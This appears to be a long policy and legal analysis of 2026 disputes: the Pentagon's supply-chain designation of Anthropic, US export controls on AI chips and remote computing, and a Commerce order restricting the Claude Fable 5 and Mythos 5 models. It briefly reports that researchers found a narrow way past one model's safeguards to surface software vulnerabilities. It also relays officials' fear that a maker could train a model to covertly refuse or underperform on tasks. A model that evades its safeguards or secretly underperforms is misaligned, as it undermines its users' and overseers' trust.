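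On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its ordinary sense and held that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" had to imply malice because it came at the end of a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority replied that people can manipulate things without bad intent, so the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" that the company had noble intentions. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that they called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

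Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like the ones before it. For example, a courthouse sign banning "guns, knives and other items" doesn't ban umbrellas. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, and argued that openly enforcing a lawful contract term is neither subversive nor deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose terms it disliked.

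The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote FASCSA years after § 3252 and replaced "subvert" with the milder "manipulate", which suggests that it wanted the new law to cover more. The change from "an adversary" to "any person" helps the majority less than it may appear to, because the people it adds, such as a criminal gang or an angry employee, could still be saboteurs.

The consequences support Henderson's position. Every software company decides what its product will and won't do. National Law Review points out that a provider that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and that an ordinary software update could count as manipulation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company that won't send staff unprotected into a war zone would also be a supply chain risk. CCIA,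 which supported Anthropic in court, objected to the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

An official would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The protection this gives a supplier depends on how closely judges check those findings, and in this case the majority accepted both.

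### The Pentagon's reliability argument

The Pentagon needs to know that its software will work during a military operation. A model's maker decides how to train it, and nobody can fully inspect the result. If the maker objects to some lawful military uses, it might train the next version to refuse those tasks or perform them badly, and the Pentagon might discover this only in combat. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," he wrote, but he thought the Pentagon could demand more from a supplier of critical AI.

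Judges Katsas and Rao had raised similar concerns when they heard the case in May. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Passing the Pentagon's tests, like passing tests before a public release, reduces the danger but can't remove it.

The Pentagon also pointed to three incidents. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. And in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

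The first incident is the most serious because, if it happened as Michael described, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an emergency. The other two are weaker evidence against Anthropic. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and Michael did not identify anything the company did to stop it. The disease agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

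Michael's memo had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later dropped this claim. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to a deployed Claude Gov model or alter the model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The two courts treated the remaining risk differently. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only "trust" distinguished Anthropic. The majority in the other court thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary.

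The Pentagon's position is harder to defend because of its agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI keeps its own safety systems running, as it says it does, it can interfere with the Pentagon's requests more directly than Anthropic could. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI has less reason to interfere because it accepted "all lawful purposes", but that argument concerns a supplier's intentions rather than its technology.

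A good reason to stop buying Claude is not necessarily a reason to designate its maker, and Lawfare wrote that "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." But cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every system, which would have taken time and money. It also doubted that the designation had done much extra harm to Anthropic's reputation, because the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Lin gave such evidence little weight because she had suspended most of the government's measures in March and Anthropic had grown under that protection. The company had estimated in her court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

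Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have constrained the Pentagon little in practice. The Pentagon objected to a company having the final say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point after the April ruling, writing that control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

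### Anthropic's retaliation argument

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for criticising the government. Lin applied the usual test, which requires the company to show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. If the company shows all three, the government has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

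Anthropic had unusually direct evidence of the government's motive. Hegseth accused it in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until after the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public refusal, before officials had written the risk assessment. Trump's ban also covered agencies that could not have been worried about battlefield reliability.

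The government did not behave as if it feared sabotage, either. Michael was still negotiating on the day Anthropic received the letters. On 17 April, the day Anthropic asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos around then.

The government's simpler explanation is that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it refused a contract term. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that the refusal is not speech, even if the company's reasons are principled. Trump's and Hegseth's posts partly fit this explanation, since both complained that Anthropic was trying to impose its terms of service on the military.

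The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted the government's explanation. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits, which suggested to the majority that the articles had not led to the designation.

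Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from those negotiations. She thought the government was privately pursuing a contract while publicly making an example of the company, and would probably have signed a deal after punishing it. Both readings are possible. But the government weakened its own case by arguing in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the disputed term on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation. If she was right, the refusal alone does not explain the designation.

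The best comparison would be a supplier that refused the same term without speaking publicly. There may be no such case, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Anthropic might well have lost the contract even if it had refused quietly. But a quiet refusal seems less likely to have led the president to ban the company from the whole government, or Hegseth to bar every military contractor from doing business with it. Anthropic's evidence of retaliation is therefore stronger for the orders of 27 February than for the narrower designation that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

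### How far the two rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. The rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, because the statutes' definitions are worded differently and a supplier can fall outside the older one but inside the newer one.

They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, which does not change with the statute.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Do they conflict? |
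|---|---|---|---|
| Does the risk have to involve malice? | Yes, under § 3252 | No, under FASCSA | No |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the government's action? | Yes | No | Largely, though Lin was also judging the posts of 27 February |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to object first? | Yes, because the government showed no urgency | No, a chance afterwards was enough | Yes, on whether the matter was urgent |

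Hegseth dated both determinations 3 March, so it would be odd if he made one to punish speech and the other for unrelated reasons. But the courts reviewed different actions. Lin considered the president's directive, Hegseth's wider ban and the § 3252 designation together, and the first two contain some of the plainest signs of hostility. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA designation.

They also disagreed about urgency. The majority pointed out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and that Anthropic was able to respond later. Its answers did not change the Pentagon's decision. Lin thought an earlier chance to respond would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the memo's mistakes about how Claude works. The wartime argument for a quick decision is reasonable, but it is weaker when the Pentagon plans to keep using the product for another six months.

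Neither Lin's court nor the D.C. Circuit has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, which had paused the government's appeal against her March order to wait for the D.C. Circuit. For now Anthropic has a permanent injunction against the measures Lin reviewed, according to National Law Review, and the FASCSA designation remains in force. Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude. The California ruling did not restore Anthropic's military business, because the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work.

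### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

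Appeals courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most, because the panel was split and its reasoning conflicts with Lin's. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court may be more reluctant to intervene in a decision about military suppliers.

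The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. If the court grants the request, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders the case. Because the designation took effect six months before the panel ruled, it would remain in force, and contractors would have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work unless the court also suspended the designation.

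## Export controls on chips and computing power

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. The controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. BIS writes these rules and grants the licences. ECRA exempts it from the usual requirement to give notice of proposed rules and take public comments, and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court. BIS can therefore change policy faster than most regulators, and it has done so several times.

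### How a chip control works

The regulations measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The main threshold for control is 4,800. A lower threshold is 2,400 for most designs and 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area.

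BIS restricts sales to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. It also requires a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June. A Beijing company therefore can't avoid the control by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

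An American company that wants to sell H200s to a Chinese buyer must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, stating who will use the chips and for what. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while "case-by-case" review starts with no presumption either way. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with memory that moves 4,800 gigabytes per second.

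| Chip | TPP | Position for sales to China after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Below the published thresholds, but BIS has required a licence since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The Federal Register text lists the rule's conditions. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States, and may not delay American orders. Buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

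Selling without a licence is a crime, and deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also put foreign firms on the Entity List. Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country, claim that the servers will stay there, and send them on to China. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of which the smugglers had relabelled with an invented brand name. Trump announced the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China.

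Licensed sales need checking too. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) describes New Matrix, one of the buyers in the *New York Times* investigation of Commerce's approvals. The company had passed the US review, but reporters found its listed address empty, and its owners had ties to a restricted private equity firm. Two analysts thought it might be a front. An official who visited the address would have had good reason to ask whether the chips would go to a prohibited user, though this evidence doesn't prove that they would have.

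### From published thresholds to individual permissions

The October 2022 controls relied mostly on published numerical thresholds. They covered chips that exceeded one threshold for performance and another for the speed at which chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its A100 and H100 and selling the modified versions in China. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the think tank CSIS, argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) overestimated the importance of connection speed and underestimated how far a developer could get by using many weaker chips.

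A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added the measure of performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold. A numerical rule is predictable, which helps honest companies plan, but they can also use it to work out exactly what they may sell next.

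The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this approach to the whole world through a tiered licence requirement, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Eighteen close partners had the easiest access, most other countries faced quotas, and arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models. Chipmakers objected to the lost sales, and many friendly governments to their tier. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It offered no replacement for 18 months.

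Officials can tighten or loosen chip controls without publishing a rule, as they did with Nvidia's H20. In April 2025 Commerce sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a named item. Nvidia stopped selling the H20 to China and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, although the chip had not changed.

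The H200 policy combines the two approaches. BIS published the thresholds and conditions, but case-by-case review lets officials refuse a buyer that meets them all. Officials have also limited how advanced the chips can be. Nvidia sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

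### The payments and the Constitution's Export Clause

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. The figure rose to 25% for the H200. Cybernews calls this a share of revenue, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes a tariff, which has been its legal form since January 2026. The chips, mostly made in Taiwan, are shipped to China through the United States, which collects the tariff when they enter.

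The main legal objection to charging a percentage of chip export sales is that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because the charge depended on the cargo's value instead of the services the ships received. A percentage of chip sales has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) separately prohibits fees for processing export licence applications.

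The government can answer that a tariff on arriving goods is an import duty, which the Constitution allows, and this is a better defence than it had for the 15% deal. But chips that stay in American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls largely on chips about to be exported, and a court might judge the charge by its effect rather than its name. The question may never reach a court, because the obvious plaintiffs, Nvidia and AMD, have little reason to challenge the arrangement that lets them sell.

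The payments also give the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on national security grounds. But the sums are small by federal standards. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for one quarter of 2026, and 25 percent of that would be $600 million.

### The interim final rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

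The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in Macau or D:5 countries, which are under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. National Law Review calculates that this limit equals 758 H200s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

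Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H200s. It rents 500 to a developer in Beijing and 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, which puts the centre over the limit, although neither customer's chips would exceed it alone. Splitting the chips between two buildings would not bring the centre under the limit if the buildings share work as a single system.

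The limit is low compared with what frontier developers use. 758 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure in the FRONTIER Act. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of similar speed, which the same 758 H200s could complete in about five months. The rule would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough computing power in one place to train a frontier model, but the company could still train a cheaper one.

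Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The control also applies to operators that already have the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the control has no exception for data centres run by American companies abroad. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Under its terms, a Chinese company could therefore still rent access to the chips in Virginia, though no longer in Malaysia.

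The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The chips that run these systems could also train a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking how the chips are used.

Three other changes affect companies that may have no Chinese customers:

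- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.
- Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.
- Factories that make or package advanced chips have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers in Israel.

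The dates come from WilmerHale and from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The December and February deadlines are calculated from the periods given in those sources.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way must arrive to keep the benefit of the old rules |
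| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies need a licence to continue |

Most unexpectedly, BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier projects "contestable". The claims are hard to reconcile with the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and a company that relied on those opinions could now face penalties.

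BIS's legal authority over remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to grant it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS can argue that it is still regulating the movement and use of hardware, over which it has clear authority. That argument is strongest when someone ships a chip and weakest when a foreign data centre takes on a new customer.

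BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule also gives officials new discretion. They will review licence applications case by case, and they can extend the five-country list.

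### Where the bills in Congress stand

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate version is S. 3519 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had not become law. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

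The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the original AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. That version would have let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can block arms sales. The revised text would impose an outright ban instead. Neither version has become law.

Congress came closest to legislating in 2025, when the Senate's annual defence bill included a requirement that chipmakers serve American buyers first. Negotiators removed it in December. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security made protecting American supply a condition of H200 export licences, but it can drop that condition without a vote in Congress.

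### What the sales figures show

Accounts of how many H200s reached China differ widely. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress a month earlier that exports were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

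| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together | Over 400,000 chips | Reuters, in Cybernews |
| US-licensed allowance for ByteDance and Tencent | Up to 100,000 chips each | James |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Financial Express |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission | About 600,000 | Reuters, in Financial Express |
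| H200s obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each | Reuters, in Financial Express |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the sales Nvidia reported for all its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. Some may have come through resellers or not been counted in that quarter, or the estimate may be too high. In any case, approvals are a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

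Beijing was the main obstacle by then. James reports that most of ByteDance's and Tencent's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but did not explain why.

Lost revenue is just as hard to measure. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. Both could be right if Nvidia replaces these buyers with others, since the lost revenue would then show up only when supply catches up with demand.

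### Smuggling and the gap between US and Chinese models

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed. At $30,000 a chip, the $160 million case announced in December 2025 would involve only about 5,000 chips. Malaysia, one of the suspected routes, plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

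Even with smuggling, Chinese developers appear to have much less computing power than their American rivals. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers from the research institute Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a small part of the world's machines, and it counts them by location, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

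The gap between Chinese and American models is narrower than the gap in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. This estimate predates Mythos and the other leading models of 2026. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, since American companies had more money and were ahead before October 2022. Chinese developers can partly make up for weaker hardware by using better methods and by training on the outputs of American models.

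### Whether denial slows China or speeds its self-sufficiency

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that computing power is the input it can least easily replace. CNAS (2023), a security think tank, published comments on the 2023 rules that called an American edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects to the H200 sales because they give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

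Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that shutting American companies out of China hands the market to local competitors and funds their research. Kessler made a similar argument in January, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

DeepSeek's experience supports the first side. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and returned to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

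Huawei's progress supports the second. In September 2023, its Mate 60 Pro phone contained a 7-nanometre processor made in China. CSIS calls this the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to get around technical limits. Rhodium Group's *All In*, written that autumn, described the controls as a bet that American innovation would outpace Chinese substitution.

Beijing's response to the H200 weakens the argument for selling American chips to China. If access to those chips kept Chinese companies dependent on them, the January policy should have slowed the move to domestic chips. Instead, Beijing restricted imports and told companies to buy Chinese chips. Huang's supporters can reply that the offer came too late, because Beijing had learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. They are probably partly right, but China had set ambitious targets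 for its chip industry in 2015, seven years before the controls.

The case for denying China chips also depends on whether Chinese factories can meet domestic demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. As long as Chinese factories can sell everything they make, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei. Once they can make enough good chips, imports would compete with Huawei's, and Huang's argument would become stronger. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay that point, so the case depends partly on how well those controls work.

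## Export controls on AI models

Until June 2026, the Commerce Department had used export controls on AI mainly to decide who could buy chips. On 12 June it applied them to two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a letter that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

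### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

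Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards, which led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so its interests were mixed.

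Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The law firm cites no source for this and also dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, so the 90-minute figure needs confirming.

Commerce did not publish the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an unnamed US official had confirmed the department sent it, but Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* on 18 June that the government had still given no official explanation. By then Bloomberg had posted a copy of the letter, and Khawam (2026) links to it in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Outsiders can therefore check the legal grounds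 that Commerce claimed, but they depend largely on Anthropic and anonymous sources for what happened between the company and the government that week.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter, also seen by reporters. It allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence and cited "significant progress" on the risks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq puts the second letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

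The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Reuters first reported the decision, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still negotiating access for its other partners.

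Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president's order on voluntary testing had disclaimed any power to require approval of new models.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country, even though the technology hasn't crossed a border. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled designs to an Indian citizen in the same office, the company has exported them to India. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt.

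Because Commerce applied this rule to Fable 5, Anthropic had to block users abroad as well as foreign nationals in the United States, whom it could not reliably identify. An internet address and a payment card suggest where someone is and where they bank, but they don't reveal citizenship. Checking passports alone would not have been enough either, because the rule treats foreigners with green cards as Americans.

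Business customers made compliance even harder. Many connect their own software to the model, so one company account can send requests from thousands of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in National Law Review that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee used the model through an internal tool or an automated agent. Anthropic might see only that a request came from a bank's account, not which employee had caused it.

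Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by keeping the models running while it sorted its users by nationality, because deliberate violations of export law are crimes. Reddie suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since an outage for American customers was bound to bring complaints. But HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which suggests that it didn't have such data before.

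The rule also applied to Anthropic's own staff, so foreign engineers who had worked on the models could no longer use them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export part of the order "just absurd", according to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*.

### Is-informed letters and the two legal grounds

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, as it had for Nvidia's H20 chip. The licence requirement applies only to the company that receives the letter, so the rules for its competitors do not change.

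Is-informed letters make the most sense when officials know something that an exporter doesn't. For example, intelligence agencies might learn that a company ordering ordinary machine tools supplies a missile programme. A private letter to the manufacturer can stop the shipment without revealing what the agencies know to the buyer or anyone else. The June letter was much broader, because it covered every foreign user of a product that Anthropic had offered to the public.

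There is also little public record of the letters. A second article in National Law Review points out that the H20 letter was disclosed only in Nvidia's own filing to investors, and that no public document recorded the reversal three months later.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce claimed two legal grounds for the June letter. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Congress wanted controls on important technologies that the existing lists had missed. The section allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress clearly expected Commerce to use letters of this kind.

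But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). The word "interim" suggests that Commerce may act before it has written a full regulation, but it is much less clear that Commerce may act before the government has identified the technology.

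The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis, but the firm found no precedent for using the section to control access by every foreign person worldwide.

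The Commerce Department could argue that the letter applied beyond China and Russia because a Russian intelligence officer in Moscow can use an account opened anywhere, including Toronto. But the officer could also use an account opened by an American in Ohio, and export law doesn't restrict Americans at home.

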